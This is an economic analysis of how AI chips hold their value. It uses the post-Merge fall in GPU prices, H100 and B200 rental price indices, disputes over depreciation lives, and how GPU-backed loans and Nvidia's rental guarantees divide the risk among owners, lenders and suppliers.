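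Gaming GPUs also became much cheaper. The RTX 3080, an Nvidia card that many miners used, sold for an average of $1,783 on eBay in December 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). The average was $1,114 by the following spring, and Tom's Hardware put it at $728 in June 2022. Harper, in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, calculates that prices fell 60% between August 2021 and August 2022. The price of Bitcoin mining machines fell 77% over roughly the same period, from $106 to $24 per terahash, based on figures in ForkLog's *WSJ reports bitcoin miners on sale with discounts exceeding 70%*.

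The difference between 60% and 77% is surprisingly small, given that one chip had millions of other potential buyers and the other had none. This is probably because GPU prices in 2021 included a large scarcity premium. The RTX 3080 launched in 2020 at a list price of about $700, and it still sold for $616 in December 2022. Gamers kept the price at roughly what the card was worth to them. A miner who had paid $700 lost about 12% on resale, while one who had paid $1,783 lost almost two thirds.

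Owners of AI chips are exposed to the same kind of loss, because buyers outside AI have no reason to refund Nvidia's high margin.

### The day Ethereum stopped mining

Ethereum's switch on 15 September 2022, known as the Merge, is a cleaner test. The network replaced mining with a system in which coin owners put down a deposit and check transactions, so computers could no longer earn anything by mining Ethereum. About 20 million GPUs had been mining it, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, along with a smaller number of machines built only for Ethereum's method of mining.

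One of these was Bitmain's Antminer E9, which went on sale in July 2022 at $9,999. It matched the mining output of 25 RTX 3080s for the launch price of about 14 (HotHardware, *Crypto Has Crashed But Bitmain Unveils A Miner*), so the same amount of mining cost 44% less than with the GPUs. Its first buyers had at most about ten weeks to use it before Ethereum mining ended.

The table gives average eBay prices for four gaming cards before and after the switch.

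| Card | August | 1–14 September | October | December | Change, early September to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $665 | $609 | $562 | $616 | +1% |
| RTX 3090 | $957 | $897 | $812 | $867 | −3% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $424 | $390 | $320 | $332 | −15% |
| RX 5700 XT | $276 | $218 | $177 | $168 | −23% |

The RTX 3080 lost 8% by October and had recovered by December. The RX 5700 XT, an older AMD card, did worse. Tom's Hardware notes that it was particularly good at mining, so mining income probably accounted for more of its price. Harper had expected GPU prices to fall by the end of the year by 15% in the best case, 25% in the middle case and 50% in the worst. The two most expensive cards in the table did better than the best case.

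These figures understate what the switch cost GPU owners, because it was expected. Harper knew of many miners who had sold their cards during the summer, and such sales must have caused some of the earlier fall in prices. Nvidia announced its next generation of cards a few days after the switch, and Tom's Hardware attributes much of September's decline to that announcement. But the new cards were expensive, which may have helped prices for the old ones recover.

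There are no equally good figures for the E9. Kryptex's *Bitmain Antminer E9*, an undated listing by a mining service, gives a later price of $2,800, which is 72% below the launch price. Some of that fall is ordinary ageing. The machine's earnings are stronger evidence. By early 2026, WhatToMine's *Bitmain Antminer E9 Mining Profitability* put its income at less than 90 cents a day on the best remaining coins, while its electricity cost $4.61 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The E9 could cover its electricity bill only at a rate below 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, whereas an RTX 3080 of the same age can still run games.

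### The small market next door

Even the Ethereum-only machines had a second use at first. Ethereum Classic, a separate coin that split from Ethereum in 2016, uses almost the same calculation and still needed miners. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) describes how BIT Mining could move its Ethereum-only machines to that coin. Blockworks' *Ex-ETH Miner Hive Blockchain Eyes Buying Opportunities Post-Merge* reports that Hive, a Canadian mining company, switched to Ethereum Classic on the day of the Merge.

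When Ethereum mining ended, too many miners moved to Ethereum Classic for all of them to keep mining profitably. Ethereum had more than 1,000 TH/s of computing power at the end, while Ethereum Classic had only 55 TH/s the day before the change (Blockworks' *Ether Price Flat After Merge as Miners Hunt for Hashrate Home*). Within hours, Ethereum Classic had roughly 215 TH/s. The number of new coins stayed the same, so each machine earned about a quarter as many as before. By November, many miners had given up, and Ethereum Classic's computing power was down to 125–135 TH/s (CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (2022)). The net increase equalled only 7–8% of the computing power that Ethereum had released.

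This is a very clear case of the fire-sale problem. Moving to other coins was technically easy, and a single owner who moved alone would have done well. But Harper estimates that all the other coins together could take only about 16% of the displaced equipment in the long run. Tom's Hardware found that most GPUs were earning less than 50 cents a day just after the switch, and that earnings were still falling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 250-watt card uses 48 cents' worth of electricity a day, which left its owner almost nothing.

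GPUs were also at a disadvantage in work that both kinds of chip could do. Hashrate Index modelled how much total computing power Ethereum Classic's network could reach before miners lost money, assuming electricity at 3 cents. A less efficient machine, typical of GPU mining, would break even at 282 TH/s, while a specialised machine could stay profitable up to 460 TH/s. CoinDesk reported that specialised machines were taking over Ethereum Classic and that GPU owners were mainly moving to another coin, Ravencoin. If AI demand shrinks without disappearing, TPUs with low running costs could similarly keep the remaining AI work, leaving GPU owners to look elsewhere.

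Demand from gamers preserved the GPUs' value. According to figures from the analysts 3DCenter in Wccftech's *Hours into the ETH Merge NVIDIA GeForce AMD Radeon graphics card prices*, shops and computer makers received nearly 50 million desktop graphics cards in the year to June 2022. The 20 million cards used in Ethereum mining therefore equalled about five months of ordinary sales, and their owners didn't all sell at once. Gamers could also put the cards straight into home computers and use them with existing software.

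AI chips have no comparable group of buyers. Even if customers outside AI spent $20 billion a year, which is a generous estimate, they would need more than 37 years to match the four hyperscalers' spending on computing equipment for 2025 and 2026. The Ethereum case is good evidence that a second use can protect a chip's price, but only if the market for that use is large compared with the stock that owners want to sell.

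### Who paid for the mining boom

Ethereum miners spent about $15 billion on GPUs during the boom, according to a report covered by Tom's Hardware. Harper valued the cards still mining when Ethereum switched away from mining at $7.19 billion. Miners had earned income in the meantime, so the difference isn't all loss, and those who had bought early or sold their coins near the peak did well.

Many companies had borrowed to buy their Bitcoin machines. Iris Energy, an Australian miner, had put some of its machines into subsidiaries so that the lender could claim those machines but not the parent's other property. In November 2022 two of these subsidiaries defaulted on about $104 million of debt. Iris estimated that their machines were worth $65–70 million. Stronghold Digital Mining, an American company, had returned about 26,000 machines to its lender that summer to cancel $67 million of debt.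 Core Scientific, one of the largest miners in the United States, filed for bankruptcy in December.

Lenders had reason to expect the machines to lose value quickly. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) cites an estimate that a Bitcoin machine had an economic life of about 16 months, because newer models used much less electricity for the same work. Mining companies, however, were spreading the cost over five years, so their accounts would still show a machine at 80% of its purchase price after one year. A lender who relied on that figure would have been badly exposed even if the price of Bitcoin had not fallen.

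In the quarter that ended in July 2022, Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 44% from the previous quarter. Nvidia said it could not measure how much of the decline was due to lower demand from miners. It took charges of about $1.3 billion that quarter, mainly for stock and supply commitments that it no longer expected to need, and another $702 million in the following quarter, largely because it expected weaker demand for data-centre chips in China. Nvidia had enough cash to wait for demand to recover, and the AI boom began within months.

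### From mining to AI

The buildings and power connections of cryptocurrency mines were easier to reuse than many of their machines. An owner of Ethereum equipment could sell the GPUs and fill the same building with Bitcoin machines, one option listed in *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR's Blog, 2022). The post estimated that Ethereum's switch away from mining had cut electricity use by only about 35%, because miners had redirected most of the power to Bitcoin.

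AI later gave these sites a more profitable use. After its bankruptcy, Core Scientific signed long contracts to house another company's AI chips, which replaced Bitcoin machines that couldn't do AI work. Iris Energy, now called IREN, also moved into AI computing, using newly bought GPUs. Hive was better placed than most miners because many of its cards were workstation and data-centre models, and it moved some of these to cloud computing.

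CoreWeave, Core Scientific's main AI customer, also started as a mining company. Three former commodities traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined Ethereum with GPUs. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, they bought cards cheaply from other miners, and in 2019 they renamed the company and began renting out GPUs for work such as film rendering. CoreWeave therefore already had a cloud business when Ethereum mining ended. Its experience running large numbers of GPUs and its relationship with Nvidia were valuable when AI companies ran short of computing power in 2023.

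CoreWeave's early GPUs helped it survive until it could build an AI business, but it built that business mostly on new data-centre GPUs, which it bought largely with borrowed money. A gaming card such as the RTX 3080 is of little use for training large models because it has only 10 GB of memory and no fast link to other cards. CoreWeave's history is therefore weaker evidence than people often assume that GPUs can be reused from one boom to the next.

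Former miners were also lucky in their timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT 11 weeks after Ethereum ended mining, and the rush to build AI services gave them a much larger market than the one they had lost. Owners of AI chips can't count on another boom of that size if AI demand falls.

### Idle data centres in China

Ethereum miners lost the work their GPUs had been doing, whereas GPU owners in China failed to find enough customers even while interest in AI was growing. After ChatGPT's success, local governments, state-owned companies and private investors in China announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of the finished centres were struggling to survive. It cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused.

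The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell accordingly, from as much as 180,000 yuan at the peak to 75,000 yuan by early 2025. Per GPU-hour, that is a fall from about $4.25 to $1.77. The lower rent was still well above an H100's running costs, so owners who could find a customer had good reason to keep operating, but many could not find one.

*Location* was one reason. Developers had put many of the centres in western and central provinces, where land and electricity were cheap. Those sites suited training, which can take weeks and doesn't depend on quick replies. But demand was moving towards running models for users, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models that others could use free of charge, so fewer companies needed to train their own. Running models for users works better close to the big cities, because distance adds delay.

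*Networking and skill* mattered as well. Training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and one slow connection can hold up all of them. Some of the builders came from other industries and had little experience with such networks. If a hall full of H100s has a poor network, the chips can't work together well enough to train a large model, so companies that train such models won't rent it. Some investors had cared more about subsidies or cheap land than about finding tenants.

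The chips did not cause these problems. They were among the most flexible and sought-after in the world, and American export rules made Nvidia's best GPUs hard to obtain in China. An owner could have sold the servers to a better-run data centre, but the building, cooling and power supply would have stayed behind, and a local government that had promised an AI industry was reluctant to dismantle one.

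The central government tried to connect the idle centres to customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the centres were running at only 20–30% of capacity and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus computing power. The government had begun to examine new projects more strictly, and it wanted the country's public computing centres to be connected in a standard way by 2028. Connecting them was difficult because some used Nvidia's GPUs and others used Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software. A shared marketplace can help a remote centre find jobs that tolerate delay, such as processing large batches of documents overnight, but it can't bring the centre closer to its users. A poorly connected cluster also still needs new network equipment before anyone can train a large model on it.

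## What rental prices and service lives show so far

GPU rents fell outside China too. By early 2025, one-year H100 contracts elsewhere typically cost $1.80–2.10 per GPU-hour, only slightly more than in China, according to the price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In that history, H100 prices fell for two years and then recovered sharply.

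| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
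| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The ranges leave out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of prices. On-demand customers rent by the hour with no commitment. The composite index combines prices from many cloud companies with a survey of contracts.

At the peak, some renters paid more than $8 an hour, according to Princeton CITP. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) dates that peak to late 2024, but SemiAnalysis' composite was already below $4 by then, so 2023 is more likely. Crosley also reports that more than 300 providers entered the market, which helps explain why rental prices fell while demand for AI was still growing. The midpoint of the one-year range reached its low of $1.70 in October 2025, 43% below its level in late 2023.

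Rents on one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40%, to $2.35, by March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs could do the same work much more cheaply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes much of the rise to AI agents that write software and to image and video generation. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about three months.

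Supply was tight as well. Contract prices for some kinds of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Customers who already had GPUs kept them, and a few sublet part of their clusters. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs to rent and sells price data, so it has direct knowledge of the market but also benefits from interest in it.

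Rents for newer GPUs rose faster. Tunguz reports that Ornn, a start-up that sells price data, put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 in late April. Over the same weeks, the B200's premium over the H200, an H100 with more memory, grew from 28 cents to $1.80, which implies that the H200 rose from about $2.03 to $3.15. In October the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% to $4.50 for the H100, 20% to $5.40 for the H200, and 19% to $8.50 for the B200 (TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*).

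The rental market showed signs of weakness in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centres, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 as Anthropic returned some. Parekh expects more chips to become available because of new limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The $11 price is still more than twice Ornn's April figure for the B200, although the two prices may cover different chips and services.

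### Why the indices disagree

On 17 December 2025 Silicon Data, another company that tracks chip prices, put the H100 at $2.10 an hour. SemiAnalysis' composite for that month was $2.81, and its range for one-year contracts was $1.45 to $2.00. These figures can all be right because they measure different things.

Advertised prices can differ from what customers pay. Cloud companies usually keep their on-demand prices fixed for months, so a change in demand first affects how many of their GPUs are in use. Between January and March 2026, the middle of the one-year range rose by about a third, while the composite fell by two cents. By then on-demand H100s had sold out, so hardly anyone could rent at an advertised price. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, 29% above the average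 for completed rentals from neoclouds.

The mix of sellers also affects an index's price level. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, and hyperscalers tend to charge more. AI CERTs reports that in June 2025 the median marketplace offer was under $2, while hyperscalers' highest spot rates were above $3. Index methods also change over time. Silicon Data's index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, but the company restated its past values that December, so its $2.10 figure may not belong to the same series.

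The index maker CF Benchmarks (2026) acknowledges that no single transparent reference price is widely established. This is a problem for the exchange companies ICE and CME, which plan to offer GPU futures, contracts that fix a price for computing at a later date (Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*). If a neocloud had used futures tied to advertised prices to protect its income, those futures might have barely moved when its contract rents changed.

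Contract length makes the largest difference to what cloud companies earn from AI computing. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their annual revenue per megawatt. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, IREN's recent three-year contracts more than $20 million, and five-year contracts at several companies $9.7–18.7 million. Building the capacity costs $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt a year when spread over five years, so the lowest-paying five-year contract brings in about enough to cover it.

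These prices imply a rough forecast of future rents. Suppose a company could earn $40 million from a megawatt in the first year and then had to find new customers. It would match the best five-year contract by earning only $13 million a year, about a third as much, for the other four years. A company that prefers the five-year contract either expects rents to fall a long way or will give up a lot of income for certainty, partly because lenders want long contracts. Some of the gap between short-term and long-term prices may also come from contracts that companies signed before rents rose.

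### The same servers over three years and six

When companies calculate their yearly profit, they spread the cost of a server over its service life, the number of years they expect to use it. Each year's share is called depreciation. Suppose a company buys $12 billion of servers that work for six years and bring in $5 billion a year after running costs. The table shows its accounts in billions of dollars, before interest and tax.

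| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year, years 1–3 | 2 | 4 |
| Profit per year, years 1–3 | 3 | 1 |
| Profit per year, years 4–6 | 3 | 5 |
| Total profit over six years | 18 | 18 |

The depreciation schedule changes when profit appears, without changing total profit or the cash the company receives. If the servers turn out to be worthless after three years, total profit is $3 billion on either schedule, but the company that chose six years will have reported $9 billion in profit by then and has to write off the remaining $6 billion of their cost at once.

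The choice of service life matters more when spending grows quickly. If a company buys $12 billion of servers in the first year, $24 billion in the second and $48 billion in the third, its depreciation in the third year is $14 billion with a six-year life and $28 billion with a three-year life. The older purchases are too small to balance the new ones, so a company that overestimates service lives can overstate its profit every year until growth slows.

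### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of writing off AI hardware too slowly. They were using service lives of four to six years, and Burry thought two to three was realistic. He estimated that the longer lives would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) reports that many large technology companies repeatedly lengthened the service lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024.

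The amount at stake has grown since Burry's estimate. The four hyperscalers bought roughly $260 billion of computing equipment in 2025 and $490 billion in 2026. If each year's purchases go into service the following January, a three-year life would add about $290 billion to depreciation over 2026–2028 compared with a six-year life, not counting anything bought in 2027. The spending figures include CPUs, storage and networking gear, which probably last longer than GPUs, and not every company assumes a six-year life. The increase since Burry's estimate comes from higher spending, so it is not evidence of how fast chips age.

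Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because that is how long they have seen the chips last and stay busy. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, which uses six years, told CNBC that the company's A100s were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, a customer took them at 95% of the original price. That batch can hardly have been typical, since one-year rents had fallen by more than 40% in two years, but it shows that some customers would still pay well for used chips.

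Amazon and Meta had already changed their assumed service lives in opposite directions. From January 2025, Amazon depreciated some servers and networking equipment over five years instead of six, citing the pace of change in AI. This raises yearly depreciation on that equipment by 20%. Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers from five years to five and a half, which lowers yearly depreciation on them by 9%. Alphabet still used six years in late 2026.

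Both decisions can be correct under American accounting rules. A service life is an estimate of how long each company will use its own equipment, and National Law Review points out that revising the estimate is neither fraud nor the correction of an error. Amazon rents many of its chips to customers who can leave for newer ones. Meta uses nearly all of its own and can move old servers to lighter work, so a longer life may suit it better. But a longer life also raises Meta's reported profit, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

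The rules also allow a company to write off more of the cost in the early years. National Law Review suggests that this might fit AI hardware better, citing a report that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. That evidence supports Burry less than it may seem to, because writing off a server in equal yearly amounts over six years would leave it on the books at half its cost after three years, while a three-year life would leave it at zero.

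Asking prices for used servers are higher than that. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median price of $324,438 for a new eight-GPU H100 server and $246,000 for a refurbished one, or 76% as much. Sellers may accept less than they ask, and the age of the refurbished servers is unknown. Higher memory prices have probably made both new and refurbished servers more expensive.

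Even if Burry is wrong about service lives, rising depreciation is likely to hold down reported profits. Companies start depreciating equipment only when they put it into service, and in late 2025 the hyperscalers had more than $100 billion of assets still under construction.

### The Princeton argument after a year

Kshirsagar's December 2025 essay for Princeton CITP makes the most careful case against long service lives. Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough second-hand buyers, and argues that a life of five or six years is realistic only if each generation of chips is put to new use before the next one arrives and older chips rent for enough to justify their cost.

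The essay compares chips with Tesla's cars. When Tesla cut the prices of new cars, used ones lost 25–30% of their value in a year, because few people would buy a used car for the price of a new one. Nvidia lowers the value of used chips without cutting prices, because about every year it releases a chip that does more work for the same money and electricity. Kshirsagar cites a Silicon Data estimate that Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient as their predecessors. He concludes that once they are widely available, data centres short of power won't be able to justify running H100s at any rent.

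Rental prices in 2026 went against that forecast. Although Blackwell GPUs had come into service in large numbers, the H100 rented for $2.74 in October, about 60% more than the low for one-year contracts a year earlier and about 30% more than Silicon Data's December figure. Neither comparison is exact, but the one-year series alone shows a similar rise. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases through 2028, when an H100 installed in 2023 would be about five years old.

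The forecast probably failed because it assumed that owners could get the newer chips. A data centre gains from replacing an H100 only if it can get a Blackwell GPU, and by March 2026 customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Kshirsagar's argument will apply again if Blackwell chips become plentiful while power stays scarce. The unsold servers reported in November make that more plausible than it was in the spring.

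An A100 rented for 64% as much per hour as an H100, although its matrix units are less than a third as fast. Kshirsagar's claim that rents had collapsed rested partly on this small gap. But running models depends more on memory speed than training does, and an 80 GB A100 reads from memory about 60% as fast as an H100. The gap is therefore about what one would expect if most renters were running models rather than training them.

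The A100 is the best example of a long life so far. Nvidia introduced it in 2020 and reports that customers still use it to train and run AI models and are signing new contracts for several years, which would take its life "toward a decade". Nvidia has an interest in this claim, since it may guarantee part of the residual value of some chips that investors finance. It doesn't say how many A100s have already left service, and those still in use may be the ones in the best locations. Nvidia's figures for the rise in H100 contract rents are the same as SemiAnalysis', so they aren't independent support.

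An H100 bought in late 2023 could have paid for itself in less than six years. If its owner rented it out on three consecutive one-year contracts at the middle of SemiAnalysis' range, about $2.98, $2.00 and then $1.70 an hour, it would have earned roughly $58,500 in three years, or $52,000 after the costs of running it in the owner's building. Hashrate Index's price for a new H100 server, about $40,600 per GPU, is a rough guide to what the owner paid. The difference has to cover interest, networking and any gaps between contracts, but the owner would have recovered most of the purchase price before rental prices rose in 2026. An owner who bought a year later would have missed the first contract and depended much more on that rise.

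### Old TPUs that work but have no price

TPUs also seem to stay useful for a long time. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that Google had seven- and eight-year-old TPUs that were fully used. These would be second- and third-generation chips, so they had stayed in use beyond a six-year accounting life and through Google's shift to large language models.

But outsiders can learn little about what the chips are worth from the fact that they are fully used. A company with as much computing to do as Google can always find work for an idle chip, such as a small model or an overnight batch job. An old TPU is worth keeping if it does that work more cheaply than a new chip would. If ten old TPUs do the work of one new chip that costs Google $1 an hour in total, each old TPU saves 10 cents an hour. If each costs 8 cents an hour to run, Google gains only 2 cents an hour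 by keeping it, so the TPU is almost worthless even though it is fully used. It may be worth much more if Google can't get the new chip at any price.

No public resale price exists for Google's TPUs. Hashrate Index tracks servers with Nvidia's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis' rental data cover Nvidia and AMD. Google has little reason to sell its old TPUs, and few outsiders could use them. A chip that only its owner uses can therefore be useful for years while being nearly impossible to sell. This isn't a problem for Google, which doesn't need to sell, but it would be for a lender who had to recover a loan by selling the chips.

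A second-hand market for TPUs may develop. Google began to record revenue from selling complete TPU systems in the quarter that ended in June 2026, and EconoTimes cites a forecast by the investment bank Evercore ISI that such sales will reach $75 billion in 2027. Some buyers will eventually want to resell their systems, and the resale prices would be the first public evidence of what a used TPU is worth to anyone but Google.

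### What would test the value of a second use

Rents in 2026 show that old GPUs can earn good money when AI companies are short of computing power, but not what they would earn if those companies needed less. Even at the low point in October 2025, three quarters of one-year contracts were above $1.45 an hour, while scientific work would support a rent of only about 30–50 cents an hour. AI customers set the price throughout, and the GPUs' ability to do other work had no visible effect on it.

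Tight credit may also have kept rents high. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its debt, which is backed by contracts with financially strong customers, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15–16%. A GB200 rack costs $4.5 million to put into service, or $62,500 per GPU. Repaying that over six years at 15% instead of 7% adds about 39 cents an hour to the rent needed to cover each GPU's cost, even if the GPU is never idle. Companies that can't charge that much won't build, so rents could stay high for a while even if demand stopped growing.

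GPU rents fell from 2023 to 2025 because supply grew faster than AI use. A GPU can therefore lose more than 40% of its rental income in two years without any fall in demand. Because AI use grew throughout, this period isn't evidence of how rents would respond if demand fell.

A real test needs a period in which customers buy less AI computing while chips are easy to get. Useful evidence would then include how far GPU rents fall compared with TPU rents for the same AI work, what share of GPU-hours goes to customers outside AI, and whether rents stop falling before owners start to switch chips off. SpaceX's price cut doesn't qualify yet, because only one large customer returned chips and there is no sign that AI use as a whole is shrinking. If other AI companies take those chips at $11, the price cut will provide no evidence about other uses.

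The B200 and B300 could provide a cleaner comparison, because they share a maker, a generation and most of their software. The B300 is better for AI and cost 12% more to rent from Nebius in October 2026, but it has almost none of the B200's 64-bit speed. The B300 should stay more expensive as long as AI customers set the price. If rents fell towards 34 cents an hour, which is about what the B200's 64-bit speed is worth to a laboratory, demand from scientific users should begin to support the B200's rent but not the B300's. If both rents kept falling together, scientific demand would have failed to protect the B200's owner.

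## Who carries the loss: owners, lenders and suppliers

When rents for AI chips fall, a customer, lender or chipmaker may lose more than the company that owns the chips. The customer may have promised to keep paying for five years, a bank may have lent three quarters of the purchase price, and the chipmaker may have guaranteed part of the income. These contracts determine who bears the loss first, and they often matter more to a lender than what the chips can do.

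### A GPU loan, step by step

Suppose a neocloud wants to buy a $1 billion cluster of GPUs, networking and storage. It first needs a customer, usually a hyperscaler or a large AI company, to sign a take-or-pay contract. The customer must pay for the computing whether it uses it or not, most often for five years. The neocloud typically puts the cluster and the contract into a separate subsidiary, as Iris Energy did with its Bitcoin machines, and the subsidiary borrows the money.

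Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, report that lenders usually advance 70–80% of a cluster's cost. They set the exact amount using the debt service coverage ratio, the cluster's yearly cash flow divided by the interest and principal due that year. For the newest kind of loan, which Nvidia supports, banks want a ratio of at least 1.3.

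The neocloud would pay about $178 million a year on a five-year, $750 million loan at 5.9% interest. If its cash flow must be 1.3 times the loan payments, the cluster has to bring in $231 million a year after running costs. That cash flow could fall by 23% and still cover the payments.

The table compares the remaining debt with the possible value of the equipment, in millions of dollars. It uses a 20–30% yearly fall in GPU value, a range that INDmoney, an investment platform, attributes to industry estimates in the Financial Times.

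| End of year | Debt left | Value, losing 20% a year | Value, losing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 617 | 800 | 700 |
| 2 | 476 | 640 | 490 |
| 3 | 326 | 512 | 343 |
| 4 | 168 | 410 | 240 |
| 5 | 0 | 328 | 168 |

Even if the equipment loses 30% of its value each year, it is always worth slightly more than the debt. The lender is therefore reasonably safe if the borrower fails while other AI companies still want the chips. Based on the earlier estimate for scientific computing, work outside AI might support a resale price of only 8–28% of a GPU's purchase price if AI demand has collapsed. At 25%, a lender who had to sell after two years would recover $250 million of the $476 million owed.

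If the cluster earns only the required $231 million a year, the neocloud that owns it keeps $53 million a year after paying the lender. Over five years that adds up to $266 million, barely more than the $250 million the neocloud put in, so nearly all its profit has to come from renting out the chips after the contract ends. The customer therefore carries most of the risk of weak demand for the first five years, and the owner carries it after that.

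### Why the customer's credit sets the price

CoreWeave has borrowed at very different rates for similar chips. It paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta, according to Nishball and colleagues. Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5.0%, so lenders charged only 0.9 percentage points for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which are not backed by any particular contract or chips, yielded about 10%.

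That comparison doesn't separate the value of the contract from the value of the chips, since the cheaper loan had both. Borrowing by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a better test. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) reports that in June 2025 xAI paid up to 12.5% interest on $5 billion of debt that gave lenders a claim on its GPUs. xAI was much less creditworthy than Meta, and lenders clearly did not think the right to seize its chips made up for this. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because lenders were less used to such loans in 2025.

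A neocloud without a strong customer can therefore borrow less. At 10% interest, the cluster's $231 million a year would support a loan of $673 million instead of $750 million, and the owner would have to raise the other $77 million elsewhere. On Nishball and colleagues' figures, raising the cost of borrowing from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

Many willing customers can't get chips because lenders want five-year contracts. Companies that run AI models for others often refuse to sign for longer than a year. The few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals in July 2026 sometimes demanded full payment in advance. A customer who pays in advance is in effect lending to the neocloud, and could lose the money if the neocloud fails.

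Nishball and colleagues expect AI debt to pass $7 trillion by 2029 and argue that hyperscalers can't back that much borrowing. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, also advises lenders, so it gains if lenders look more closely at the chips and the market for them. But the prices support its account that lenders now rely mostly on the customer.

### What a lender holds after a default

The lenders to xAI have the right to take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money, but they would have to keep it running. Meta counted 148 GPU failures and 72 GPU memory failures in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. From these records, McNulty estimates that about 9% of GPUs in a large cluster fail each year. At that rate, about 50 of Colossus's GPUs would fail each day.

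Some faulty GPUs keep running but give wrong results, which can spoil a training run without anyone noticing. The staff who know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable may leave when the company fails. A cluster could therefore lose value within weeks, even if the market price of GPUs stayed the same.

In *KEEP THE “INFRA” IN AI INFRA* (2026), the law firm BCLP advises lenders to secure the right to step into the borrower's contracts, replace the operator and use the software. Lenders also need enough cash to survive a period without income. If a lender has a claim on the chips but not on the building's power supply, it may have to move the chips, which is difficult with liquid-cooled racks.

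Some lenders accept this risk but lend a smaller share of the cost. For xAI's second cluster, McNulty describes a company set up to buy Nvidia's GPUs and lease them to xAI for five years. It planned to raise $12.5 billion in debt and $7.5 billion from shareholders, so lenders would provide 62.5% of the money. Nvidia was to provide up to $2 billion of the shareholders' money, so it would be among the first to lose if the chips failed to earn enough.

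### Nvidia's promise to rent

Nvidia also takes on risk by promising to rent computing from neoclouds that buy its GPUs. According to Nishball and colleagues, such a promise typically lasts six years and sets a minimum price for each year. The neocloud can rent the computing to anyone else for any period. If it finds no customer, Nvidia pays the minimum. If the neocloud charges a customer more than the minimum, Nvidia takes part of the difference.

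Their example is a GB300 with a first-year minimum of $3.68 an hour and a 40% share for Nvidia. They expect a neocloud to charge $6.75 an hour on one-year contracts. The table adds a weaker market in which the rent is $4.00 an hour.

| First year, dollars per GPU-hour | Customer pays | Nvidia receives | Neocloud receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rent | 6.75 | 1.23 | 5.52 |
| Weaker market | 4.00 | 0.13 | 3.87 |
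| No other customer | 0 | Pays 3.68 | 3.68 |

The minimum falls over time and averages $2.36 over the six years. With one-year customers throughout, the neocloud would earn an annual return of 25.4%, compared with 40.7% if it could build the same cluster without Nvidia's help. If all its income came from Nvidia, its return would be about zero or slightly negative, but it could still pay its lenders. Banks therefore size their loans as if Nvidia were the only customer.

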